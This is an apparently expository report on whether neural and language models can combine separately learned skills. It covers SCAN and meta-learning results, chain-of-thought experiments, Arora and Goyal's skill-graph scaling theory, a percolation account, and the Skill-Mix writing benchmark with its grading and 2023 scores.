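# Compositional generalization: whether AI models can combine learned skills in ways they were never trained on

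## What compositional generalization means and how it is tested

Compositional generalization is the ability to combine things learned separately. The most familiar examples come from human language. A child who knows the word "backwards" and learns the verb "skip" can follow an instruction to skip backwards without being taught the combination. In machine learning, the question is whether a trained model can combine abilities that never occurred together in its training data.

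Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, give an example from translation. Suppose a model's training data pair English sentences with French ones, and French sentences with German ones, but never English with German. If a user asks for a German translation of an English sentence, the model could translate it into French and then into German. It has been trained on each step, but never on the two in sequence.

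In this report, a *skill*, or atomic skill, is an ability that a given study treats as one unit. Experimenters choose the unit, which might be translating from English to French, using a metaphor, recalling one fact or applying one function to a string. A *composite ability* needs two or more skills, applied together or in sequence. A *held-out combination* is one that experimenters keep out of the training data, although each skill in it appears there. Compositional generalization is measured as success on held-out combinations.

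*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. Each task is a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per requirement. Suppose training contains (1,0) and (0,1), tasks with one requirement each, but never (1,1), which has both. The Cartesian product, which is the set of all combinations of the values each entry takes in training, does contain (1,1). A model that gives the right distribution of answers on the training tasks generalizes compositionally if it also gives the right distribution on a strictly larger set of tasks from that product. That set can exclude combinations that make no sense. The definition is stricter than anything an experiment can check, and in practice researchers count correct answers.

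The question is hard to avoid because the number of possible combinations grows so fast. N skills can form N!/(k!(N−k)!) different sets of k, so 1,000 skills give about 41 billion sets of four. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) use this count in *SKILL-MIX*, a test of writing with randomly chosen skills, to argue that a model that can combine random sets of k skills must sometimes produce combinations it never saw in training. For k = 4, the count alone does not quite prove this, because one fifty-word example of each combination would total about two trillion words, and the largest training corpora contain trillions. But real text repeats a few combinations often and never includes most of the others, and at k = 5 there are already 8 trillion combinations. Outside writing, the number of possible tasks is unlimited. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Reasoning in Language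 Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that no one can train a model on every mathematics problem or program it may encounter.

### What "absent from training" can mean

When people say that a model did something it wasn't trained on, they may mean different things. Sometimes only the exact example is new, as when a model trained on "run and look twice" and "walk twice and run" is tested on "run and walk twice". Most sentences given to a language model are new in this weak sense. In a harder test, the training data includes two skills separately but never in the same example. An experimenter can also leave one of the parts out of training entirely, but then a failure is no evidence about whether the model can combine parts, because it never learned one of them.

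Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested these conditions separately in small models that they trained from scratch. The models learned two operations on strings of letters: moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and rotating the whole string by one position. Each problem applied two operations in a row. The models' full solutions were right 100% of the time on pairs of operations that occurred in training. They were right 0.01% of the time when training contained three of the four possible pairs and the test used the fourth, and 0% of the time when one operation was missing from training altogether. A missing combination therefore lowered accuracy about as much as a missing operation. This may be because there were only two operations, since training on just three pairs does little to make a model store the operations separately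 from the pairs.

A problem may use only familiar skills in familiar combinations and still need more steps than any training example. Solving such a problem is called *length generalization*, and a model can succeed at it but fail at recombining skills, or the reverse. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two using older terms from linguistics, "productivity" for length and "systematicity" for recombination. They also argue that nobody can judge a model's ability to recombine parts without specifying what the parts are and in which contexts they appeared in the training data. Many disagreements in this field come from ignoring this requirement.

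### How models learn, and where the combining happens

Most language models acquire their abilities in stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge amount of text. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), it produces its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct final answer. Few outsiders can search the pretraining text, so it is hard to make sure that a model has never seen a particular combination of skills. Many researchers therefore invent words and operations that no existing text contains, or train small models from scratch.

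A model can combine skills in several ways. In *latent reasoning*, it combines them inside the network before writing its first word. In a *chain of thought*, it writes out intermediate steps before the answer. This changes the problem considerably, because each step can be one the model has practised, and the model can read the earlier results in the text. An outside program can also do part of the work. The *harness*, the program around a language model, controls the input to each call and what happens to the output, so it can feed the result of one skill into the next. A model can also use a *shortcut* to reach the right answer without combining any skills. To answer the two-hop question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", a model should first identify John Lennon, but it may just have seen the song and Yoko Ono mentioned together.

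An experiment by Liang and colleagues shows how much it matters whether a model writes out its steps. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on five operations over strings of symbols, such as reversing a string or duplicating it. They isolated one operation at a time, so that it appeared in training only by itself, never in a chain with others. When the model wrote out its steps, it solved 93.6% to 99.5% of three-step problems, depending on which operation was isolated. Without written steps, it solved 54% when the isolated operation was "reverse" and 39% when it was "duplicate".

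Even those lower figures may overstate the model's ability to recombine operations. If the test problems draw equally on all five operations, about half of the three-step chains do not contain the isolated operation, so a model that cannot recombine could still score around 50%. Nine-step chains are a better test, since only 13% of them would lack the isolated operation. On these, the model scored 87% with written steps and 6% without them for "reverse", and 67% with and 3% without for "duplicate". No training chain had more than five steps, so these problems also test whether the model can handle longer chains.

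### SCAN

The design of that experiment goes back to SCAN, a set of commands that Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. The paper addressed an old dispute about neural networks and human thought. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that human thought is systematic: anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can understand "Mary loves John". They held that neural networks do not explain why this is so. Lake and Baroni gave the example of a person who learns what the invented verb "dax" means and can immediately understand "dax twice".

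SCAN contains 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and each has exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. Words such as "twice", "around", "opposite", "and" and "after" work the same way with any verb. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the usual design for machine translation at the time, to read a command word by word and output actions one at a time. They tried 180 configurations and ran each five times.

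The easiest test trained networks on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest. The best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. Even when trained on only 4% of the commands, the configuration that did best overall got about 93% right. The test commands were new, but nearly all their pieces had appeared in training commands.

For the length split, the networks were trained on every command that needs up to 22 actions and tested on commands that need 24 to 48. The configuration that did best on this split averaged 20.8% accuracy, and the one that did best overall averaged 13.8%. Some of the errors came from ending the output at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced the output to the correct length, the best configuration's accuracy on this split rose to 60.2%.

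The "jump" split corresponds to the "dax" example. Training included every command for "walk", "run" and "look", simple or composed, but "jump" appeared only on its own. It made up about a tenth of all presentations so that the networks would learn it well. The test used composed commands with "jump". The best configuration on this split scored 1.2%, and the configuration that did best overall scored 0.08%.

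The same test with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3%. The action LTURN is common in the training data because the action sequences for "walk left" and "run left" both begin with it. The networks had therefore seen the action in combination, even though they had never seen the phrase "turn left" in combination. JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump". The network's internal representation of "jump" was also isolated. Its nearest neighbour had a similarity of only 0.15 (where 1 is identical direction), whereas "run" had similarities of 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk".

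The test is arguably too severe, because nothing in the training data shows that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk", as Lake and Baroni conceded. They added some composed "jump" commands to training to see how many the networks would need. Eight brought accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3%, sixteen to 77.8% and thirty-two to 88.4%. A learner that had found the rule for "twice" would not need thirty-two examples. But thirty-two is a tiny share of the possible "jump" commands, so the networks did generalize once they had a few composed examples.

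*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, raises a different objection, that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. Vegner and colleagues conclude that simple modelling tricks can earn a high score without any systematic structure inside the model. Newer designs still fail on the "jump" split when they are small and learn from SCAN alone. In experiments from *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), two-layer versions of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, scored zero on that split under all four training settings.

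Large pretrained models can do well on SCAN with the right prompt. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 a handful of worked examples and prompted it to break each command into shorter ones and solve them in order. It got 99.7% of the length split right, compared with 16.2% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. SCAN had been public for years, so some of it may have been in the pretraining data, but memorized answers should have helped with the ordinary prompt too. The setup also helped the model, because the worked examples covered the meaning of every kind of command, each call built on earlier answers, and a short script expanded expressions such as "LOOK" * 2 into the final actions.

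### What meta-learning changed

Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported that a standard transformer could pass the "jump" test. They changed the training but made almost no change to the architecture. They trained the network on many *episodes*, each with its own small language, rather than on one fixed language. Each episode has a few study examples, which show some words in combination and at least one word only by itself, followed by a query that uses the isolated word in a combination. The network must answer using the study examples. Over many episodes, it practices the skill that the "jump" split tests, with different words each time. Its weights stay fixed at test time.

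For SCAN, the episodes were made by shuffling which words carried which meanings. On the "jump" split, the same kind of transformer had an error rate of 99.27% with ordinary training and 0.22% with this method. The "around right" and "opposite right" splits hold out combinations of familiar words, and error rates on them fell from 51% and 100%, respectively, to less than 0.1%. In a separate task with invented words and coloured circles, 25 people answered correctly 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%.

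On the length split, the error rate stayed at 100%. It was also 100% on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a similar benchmark in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni say the method works when the new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the query does not resemble its study examples. The episode has to be *in-distribution*, meaning drawn from the same kind of data as the training examples. The network fails on *out-of-distribution* episodes, which are drawn from a different kind.

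Critics have since found narrower limits than that. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) ignored the arbitrary labels and compared the underlying rules. In 179 of the 200 validation episodes, the combination of operations had already occurred in the 100,000 training episodes. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) generated 100 random queries in the small language Lake and Baroni had used for their test, and ran each with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none. Training had included rules that repeat an item two to eight times, but the network could not learn to repeat an item once or nine times.

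That last failure lies outside the training episodes, where Lake and Baroni had not claimed the network would succeed. Another failure is harder to excuse because it falls within the range of rule lengths used in training. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained the network without rules of length four, it could not reliably handle them, even though its training included both shorter and longer rules. They did not test people on their new queries, and people had also made mistakes on the original ones, so it remains unclear how far the network falls short of human performance.

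### Two inferences

Arguments about what models can do often rest on one of two inferences, the first being that a model cannot do what it was not trained to do. Zhao and colleagues defend a general form of this inference, arguing that the success of written reasoning depends on how closely a test problem resembles the training data. The near-zero scores on their held-out pair and on SCAN's "jump" split fit this view. Qwen3-4B's success with an operation it had been trained on only in isolation does not fit unless "resembles" is stretched to cover any problem whose individual steps are familiar, and the inference then rules out little.

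The other is "it knows the parts, so it can do the whole". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought something like this was true of human minds, but it does not hold for models in general, as shown by the networks that could handle "jump" and "twice" but not "jump twice". It can also fail by degrees. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on single operations only and let it write out its steps, it solved 91.8% of three-step problems, 63.1% of five-step, 36.3% of seven-step and 22.3% of nine-step ones. If it had made independent errors at the rate implied by its three-step score, a little under 3% per step, it would have solved 77% of the nine-step problems. Some of the shortfall may arise because the strings get longer as the model duplicates them, but the model's accuracy on single steps was a poor guide to its accuracy on the whole chain.

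## Arora and Goyal's theory of why skill combinations improve with scale

Lake and Baroni could keep "jump" out of every composed command in their training data, but nobody has that much control over the text used to train a large language model. When a bigger model handles more combinations of skills than a smaller one, it may be better at combining skills, or its training text may just have included more of the combinations. People who suspect the latter sometimes call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper that the linguist Emily Bender co-wrote.

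In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University and Anirudh Goyal of Google DeepMind argue that competence at combinations of skills should grow with scale almost as fast as competence at single skills, and that a large model becomes competent at many combinations that its training text never contained. Their mathematical argument starts from a scaling law, an observed formula for how prediction errors shrink as a model and its training data grow, and adds assumptions about how skills occur in text. It does not describe what happens inside the network.

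### The skill graph

Arora and Goyal model language as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. The points on one side are skills, and those on the other are pieces of text, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. Lines join each piece of text to the skills a reader needs to understand it. A skill could be working out what a pronoun refers to, understanding the word "because", or knowing that demonstrations sometimes turn violent. The theory doesn't require anyone to list the skills, and there can be very many of them, provided they are far outnumbered by possible pieces of text.

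The theory assumes that each text piece needs exactly k skills, where k is a fixed number such as 8. "Nature" draws these skills randomly and independently, and an unknown process turns them into text. To make this plausible, Arora and Goyal use a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To know who "they" are, a reader needs pronoun resolution, a grasp of causes, and some knowledge of councils, permits and demonstrations. Another text with an ambiguous pronoun might be about cooking or football and need quite different skills alongside pronoun resolution.

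To measure understanding, Arora and Goyal imagine a second unknown process that inserts multiple-choice questions into the text at test time, such as "Who feared violence?" The model has never seen such questions in training. Its competence on a skill is its success rate on the questions in all text pieces that need that skill. Similarly, its competence on a k'-tuple, a set of k' skills, is its success rate on the questions in all text pieces that need every skill in the set.

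Yu and colleagues point out that with this definition, the theory never has to specify what it means to "combine" skills, which would be hard to do. A wrong answer counts against every skill the text needs and every combination of those skills. Arora and Goyal call this accounting conservative. If a model has mastered four of the skills a text needs but fails because it is weak on a fifth, the failure counts against all five. True competence could therefore be higher than the theory's figures.

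### Excess loss

A language model's *loss* measures how little probability it gave to the words that actually came next. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a human writer could have continued the sentence in several ways. The rest, called *excess loss*, comes from the model's errors. If a model gives equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators when a human reader is certain of the answer, all of its loss on that question is excess.

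Arora and Goyal use the scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to their Chinchilla models in 2022:

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The constant 1.61 is the unavoidable part of the loss, and the other two terms are the excess. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.11, of which 0.50 is excess. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, the loss is 1.86, of which 0.25 is excess. The total loss falls by 12%, while the excess halves. Arora and Goyal use this difference to explain why small improvements in loss can go with large changes in what a model can do.

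Arora and Goyal link prediction to understanding by assuming that a model's average loss on the inserted questions tracks its excess loss on ordinary text to within about 10%. In partial support, they prove that wherever a model has excess loss ε, there is a two-way question that it answers wrongly with a probability of at most √(2ε). They concede that these questions are artificial, since each one asks whether the next word is in list A or list B. The proof is also weaker than the assumption because halving ε lowers this bound by only 29%, whereas the result about combinations needs the loss on the questions to halve.

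### The theorem

Suppose a model's average loss on the questions is 0.05 per text piece. Arora and Goyal count a text piece as an error if the loss on its questions is at least 1/2, so at most 10% of text pieces can be errors. They call this share θ.

The model's errors may be spread unevenly across skills, so it doesn't necessarily fail about 10% of the time on each one. Because the model trained on text from the same graph, where it errs may depend on the graph in ways nobody understands. In the simplest case, where all skills and all text pieces are equally common, counting lines shows that the failure rate averages 10% across skills, but the rates for individual skills can differ widely. With k = 8, the erroneous texts could be exactly those that need at least one skill from a particular 1.3% of the list, and the model would then fail every time on each of those skills.

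So the theorem has to hold wherever the errors fall. It has two adjustable numbers: α is the share of skills for which it promises nothing, and β is how many times worse than average the remaining skills may be. The condition is

H(θ) − kθ · KL(βα‖α) < 0

where H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1−θ) log(1−θ), and KL(βα‖α) = βα log β + (1−βα) log((1−βα)/(1−α)). The second quantity is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the proportion βα is from the proportion α. (Arora and Goyal write it out in a longer but equal form.) If the condition holds, then almost certainly at least a share 1−α of the skills have at most a share βθ of their text pieces among the errors.

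The inequality compares two exponents. With M text pieces, there are about 2^(H(θ)M) ways to choose which of them are errors. A given choice breaks the guarantee only if a share βα of the lines from the erroneous texts goes to a group containing only a share α of the skills. If the lines are random, the probability of this is about 2^(−kθM·KL). If this probability shrinks faster than the number of choices grows, almost certainly no choice of errors breaks the guarantee. The number of ways to choose the group of skills hardly matters, because there are far fewer skills than texts.

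If θ = 0.1, k = 8, α = 0.2 and β = 3.1, then βα = 0.62 and, with logarithms to base 2, H(0.1) = 0.469 and KL(0.62‖0.2) = 0.604. Multiplying 0.604 by kθ = 0.8 gives 0.483, and 0.469 − 0.483 = −0.014, so the condition narrowly holds. At least 80% of skills therefore have at most 31% of their text pieces among the errors. With the other values unchanged, the condition fails when β is below about 3.07.

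The guarantee would fail only if the erroneous texts, which make up a tenth of the total, had an average of about five of their eight skills from one particular fifth of the skill list. The average expected by chance is 1.6, and only about 1% of all texts have five or more skills from that fifth, so there are too few such texts to make up a tenth of the total.

Simple averaging shows that if the average failure rate is 10%, at most a fifth of skills can have a failure rate of 50% or more. The theorem lowers that 50% to 31%. With sixteen skills per text, the figure falls to about 24%, and with two, no value of β satisfies the condition at α = 0.2. Arora and Goyal infer that more demanding text should teach skills more effectively at the same loss, although they know of no scaling study that separates texts by quality. They also extend the theorem to skills and texts that are not equally common,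 and find that combinations of frequent skills should emerge sooner.

### From single skills to combinations

Now suppose a larger model has half the loss, 0.025 per text piece. If we shuffle the test texts and join them two at a time, keeping all their questions, the average loss per joined piece is 0.05, so at most 10% of joined pieces are errors, the same share as before. Each joined piece needs sixteen random skills, which make eight random pairs. If each pair counts as one composite skill, the theorem applies with the same θ and k, so at least 80% of skill pairs have at most 31% of their joined pieces among the errors.

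The same argument works for joining any number of texts. If the loss falls by a factor of k', the guarantee that previously applied to single skills applies to k'-tuples of skills. By the scaling law, a tenfold increase in scale roughly halves excess loss, so each such increase doubles the size of the tuple, from single skills to pairs, then to sets of four and sets of eight. Arora described this as "K doubles" in *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs* (2023), a short talk on the theory.

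"Tenfold" here must mean ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes about a hundred times the computation. Summaries often omit the requirement that both increase. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024) refers to ten times the parameters or the data, and *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which builds on the same framework, mentions only the parameters. In the example above, ten times the parameters alone would reduce excess loss by about 17%.

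The claim about unseen combinations comes from the same kind of count that Yu and colleagues later made for their writing test. Suppose there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at single skills. The theory then guarantees that after three tenfold increases, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens is as good at sets of eight skills. There are about 2.5 × 10^27 such sets. If every 100 tokens of training text formed a piece that needed sixteen skills, each piece would contain 12,870 sets of eight, and the training text could cover at most one set in two trillion. A model competent at even 10% of the sets must therefore be competent at a great many it never saw.

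The joining step makes this weaker than it sounds. A joined piece might be a news report followed by a recipe, with one skill of a pair needed in the report and the other in the recipe, so the model can pass by understanding each half separately. There is also a problem with combinations inside a single text. An error counts equally against every skill in the text and every combination of those skills, so in the simplest case the average combination of up to k skills scores as well as the average skill, however small the model is. The framework treats every text as a test of k skills at once and doesn't separately measure how hard they are to combine.

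The theory therefore assumes most of the generalization in its premises. If each text requires eight skills drawn at random from 10,000, nearly every test text requires a combination that no training text did. A model with low loss on such texts already handles new combinations, and the theorem only limits how unevenly its remaining errors can be distributed. Arora and Goyal acknowledge this, describing the scaling law as quantifying "a powerful inductive bias", a tendency of trained models to find solutions that carry over to new text. Their contribution is to show how much follows from that tendency if skills do mix at random.

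### Whether skills mix at random

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that skills are drawn independently. If skills come in familiar groups, test texts mostly repeat combinations from the training data, and a low test loss is weak evidence that a model can handle new ones. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician then at Microsoft who was not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that the assumptions "are not crazy by any means". The Winograd example supports some mixing, since pronouns appear in texts on every subject. The independence assumption is less convincing for skills like integrating a function and recognizing a legal precedent, which rarely occur in the same paragraph.

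Arora and Goyal anticipate part of this objection by letting the full body of text consist of several clusters, such as news, science and code, which use the same list of skills in separate texts. But the draws of skills within each cluster are still independent, and the theory cannot predict how fast the loss falls in any one cluster. The conservative accounting ensures a cautious estimate only if skills are independent.

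Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, make the opposite assumption, that certain skills frequently occur together and that complex combinations follow a power law, with a few common ones and many rare ones. They used the co-occurrence of skills in real instructions to choose combinations for synthetic training examples, and compared this method with pairing skills at random. Each method supplied about 4,000 examples. On WildBench, a test of complex user requests, an instruction-trained version of Llama-3-8B scored 34.2 before the extra training, 30.8 after training on random combinations and 36.3 after training on the structured ones. This is only indirect evidence about natural text. Wei and colleagues suggest that random pairing may have done worse because it produced incoherent instructions, but incoherent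 pairs would also be rare in natural text.

Models also seem to master some skills only after others. *SkillEval* (2026) compared many language models and found that almost every model that could handle dice-roll problems could also handle divisibility, while most models that could handle divisibility failed on dice rolls. Such associations were stronger than chance would produce. They concern the skills that models master rather than the skills that texts require, so they do not directly contradict the assumption that a text's skills are drawn independently. But the skill graph has no lines between skills, so it cannot represent one skill as a prerequisite for another.

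### What the guarantee covers

The theorem concerns text from the same distribution as the training data. If two skills almost never occur together in that distribution, there is hardly any text on which to measure competence on the pair, so that competence means very little. Arora and Goyal acknowledge this limit and add that a model may never learn some skills and combinations. Yet people are most interested in rare combinations. Skill-Mix, the writing test that grew out of the theory, goes beyond the theorem because it combines skills at random and asks models to write text rather than answer questions.

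Another weakness is the assumption that excess loss tracks wrong answers. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that two models with the same loss can differ somewhat on language tasks. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) collects evidence of larger gaps, including tasks on which accuracy levels off while loss keeps improving and some on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. These findings are evidence against any simple rule that lower loss improves performance on every task, but they do not refute the assumption, which requires only that *some* suitable set of questions exists. Someone defending the theory could always say that a given benchmark contains the wrong questions. The doubling rule is hard to test for the same reason. It is also a lower bound, so a faster rise would not contradict it.

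Among recent studies, *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) comes closest to testing the theory. They tested open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 versions of each model saved during pretraining. The tests covered 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals, and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task reached the accuracy threshold no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it reached the threshold before one of its parts, and in three before both.

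That order is broadly what we would expect if models learn combinations soon after single skills. But nobody had removed the combinations from the pretraining text, so the models may have seen some of them. Models usually scored zero throughout training on composites that involved reversing a word. The theorem allows for such failures because it exempts a share α of skills or tuples, but it doesn't identify which ones will fail.

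Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task would rise during training, using the curves of tasks with similar internal representations. When they could use only simple tasks, the average prediction error grew by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. Composite tasks evidently share something that simple tasks lack, which poses a problem for a theory that treats a combination as nothing more than a set of skills.

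A more general complaint is that the theory has no mechanism. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that a claim of emergence in a system that learns from complex data should describe both the overall behaviour and the local mechanisms that produce it. Arora and Goyal left out the mechanisms on purpose, because the mathematics of training is too difficult. They also see an advantage in a purely statistical argument, because it shows which improvements are unsurprising and makes the phenomena it cannot explain more interesting. They add that transformers may have mechanisms that make skills emerge faster than the theory implies, but a mechanism could also make particular combinations harder, as with the reversed words.

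### Composition as a connected network

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, offer a different account that also begins with a graph. In their account, a language model learns concepts from texts, and those concepts make skills possible. The model learns a concept when it is trained on a text in which that concept is the only one it does not yet know. They borrowed the mathematics of this process from error-correcting codes. Advanced skills also require simpler ones.

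Nayak and Varshney explain composition with a second graph, which contains only skills. Two skills have a direct link if they occur together often enough in the training data and the model has learned the prerequisites of both. They assert that composition is *transitive*: if training combines skill A with B, and B with C, the model can combine A with C. In their theory, the model can do a task that needs several skills if a chain of links joins every pair of them.

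Random graphs of this sort have a well-known threshold. With S skills and a probability p that any two have a direct link, the average skill has about pS links. While pS is below 1, the graph consists of small fragments. Above 1, a *giant component* appears, a single connected group that holds a substantial share γ of all skills, where

γ = 1 − exp(−pSγ)

A task that needs m skills is solvable if all of them belong to the giant component, so accuracy is at least γ^m. (Experiments with image generators also suggest that accuracy on a combination is a product of this kind.) With 1,000 skills and an average of two links each, γ is 0.80, and accuracy on four-skill tasks is at least 40%. With three links each, γ is 0.94 and the figure is 78%, although training has combined only 0.3% of all pairs. Some skills are still outside the component. *Asymptotic properties of random monomial ideals* (2026)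 explains that connecting every skill to the rest of the graph requires p to exceed (ln S)/S, which for 1,000 skills is about seven links each.

Arora and Goyal expect the number of skills a model can combine to grow steadily as loss falls, whereas Nayak and Varshney expect a sudden jump when the giant component forms. If a task mixes skills of many levels, the jumps can blend into a smooth curve, or have plateaus between them if the levels fall into separate groups. A plateau may therefore mean that another jump is coming, but nobody could tell this from the plateau alone. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, including Nayak and Varshney, have since extended the giant-component model to written reasoning, which they treat as a partly random walk from skill to skill along the links between them.

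Nayak and Varshney assume transitivity without deriving it, and the small-scale evidence for it is poor. The two string operations in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had such a link, yet the models almost always failed on the held-out pair. The SCAN results are mixed. The networks failed on "jump" when it had no links to other words, as the theory would predict, but their accuracy rose only gradually as Lake and Baroni added composed "jump" commands. Nayak and Varshney require several joint occurrences before a link forms, but they treat a link as either present or absent, which does not explain the partial success.

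The idea of a connectivity threshold has better support in another setting. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) reports experiments with transformers trained on an artificial language of objects and properties. The training data included only some of the object-property pairs, and the experiments tracked when the models learned which properties suit a whole class of objects. The theory of random graphs with two kinds of points predicts that the timing of this transition shifts with the square root of the number of properties. Dividing training time by that square root made the transitions for different numbers of properties line up. This supports connectivity as an account of how models fill in missing object-property pairs, where one property can stand in for another of the same class. The experiments don't show that the account extends to skills such as pronoun resolution and arithmetic,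 which can't substitute for one another in this way.

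## Skill-Mix, a test of writing with randomly chosen skills

Later in 2023, Yu, Arora, Goyal and three colleagues built Skill-Mix, a test that goes beyond what Arora and Goyal's theorem covers. They draw k skills at random from a list, draw a topic, and ask a model for a short text on that topic that uses all k skills.

Yu and colleagues had no control over the models' pretraining text, so Skill-Mix, unlike SCAN, has no strictly held-out combinations. They chose skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, so that each would appear in any large model's training text, and relied on the number of possible combinations to make most random draws new.

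### The task

The list has 101 skills from logic, rhetoric, literature, everyday physics and theory of mind (reasoning about what people think and feel). Yu and colleagues took candidate skills from textbooks and Wikipedia and kept those that an average college student could understand. They dropped skills that turn up by accident in almost any text, and some that combine badly with others, such as situational irony. They deliberately chose 100 rare topics, including sewing, beekeeping and the Ottoman Empire. Each topic and its synonyms make up about one word in a million in Google's word-frequency data. Yu and colleagues published only ten of the skills and ten of the topics, so that developers could not train their models for the test.

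The prompt includes a definition and an example of each skill. The text may have at most k−1 sentences, so at least two of the skills must share a sentence. This makes it harder for a model to write a separate sentence for each skill, which was a weakness of the joined texts in Arora and Goyal's proof. But at k = 6, four of the skills could still have a sentence to themselves.

In one example, GPT-4 had to write three sentences about dueling that used a metaphor, common-sense physics, self-serving bias and a statistical syllogism, which is an argument from what is mostly true to a particular case. Its answer began with the metaphor "My victory in this dance with steel" and used physics by saying this victory was as certain as the fall of a dropped object. For the syllogism, the speaker reasoned that most renowned duelists are nimble, so he must be too. He showed self-serving bias by insisting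 that only uneven ground could make him lose. GPT-4 wrote four sentences instead of three, but corrected this when asked to check its answer.

In the standard procedure, every model first answers without writing a plan. The evaluator then asks it to improve its answer, and only the second version counts. Yu and colleagues tried six questions with k = 4 themselves and took more than seven minutes on each, on average.

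### Who grades the answers

An answer can earn k+3 points: one for each skill, one for staying on topic, one for making sense and one for keeping to the sentence limit. The grading of skills can be strict. One example text, modelled on GPT-4's output, was supposed to contain a modus ponens, an argument of the form "If P then Q. P. Hence Q." It stated what would follow if needles were keys to crafting melodies, but it never asserted that they were or drew the conclusion, so it earned no point for that skill.

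For each of 100 random combinations of skills and topic, a model wrote three answers, and GPT-4, the main grader, graded each answer three times. A short program took the majority vote on each point, because the graders made mistakes adding up totals. The full-mark rate is the share of combinations for which at least one of the three answers earned every point. This measure is generous to the model. If all combinations were equally hard and the three attempts were independent, a 14% chance of success per attempt would be enough for a rate of .36.

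Yu and colleagues also used LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, to grade answers to 30 combinations. It graded far more leniently than GPT-4, especially for models in its own family. With GPT-4 as the grader, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat had a full-mark rate of .28 at k = 2 and .02 at k = 3. When it graded its own answers, the rates were .90 and .47. It also gave the smallest LLaMA-2 model .33 at k = 3, compared with .17 for Mistral-7B, although GPT-4 gave both models zero. Yu and colleagues found a similar but smaller bias within the GPT family, which matters because GPT-4 gave the study's best scores to its own answers.

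As a check, five researchers in language processing graded five of GPT-4's answers at k = 4, a total of 35 points. The researchers' marks on each point had an average standard deviation of 0.26. On average, GPT-4's mark differed from the researchers' mean by 0.26 and LLaMA-2's by 0.27, so Yu and colleagues concluded that both models were reasonable graders compared with people. But the check is poor evidence that either grader is free of bias, because the two got nearly the same result despite disagreeing enormously about LLaMA-2's answers, none of which were included. Yu and colleagues also read samples of the grading and found GPT-4 more accurate.

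### The 2023 scores

The table gives full-mark rates with GPT-4 as the grader. Yu and colleagues stopped testing a model at higher values of k once its rate fell below .05.

| Model and scoring | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .94 | .68 | .52 | .36 | .29 |
| GPT-4, no credit for a skill it names | .91 | .63 | .45 | .24 | .19 |
| GPT-4, the same without common skills | .95 | .66 | .48 | .12 | .08 |
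| GPT-3.5-turbo | .53 | .20 | .08 | .04 | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | .28 | .02 | .00 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | .22 | .05 | .02 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | .05 | .00 | .00 | – | – |

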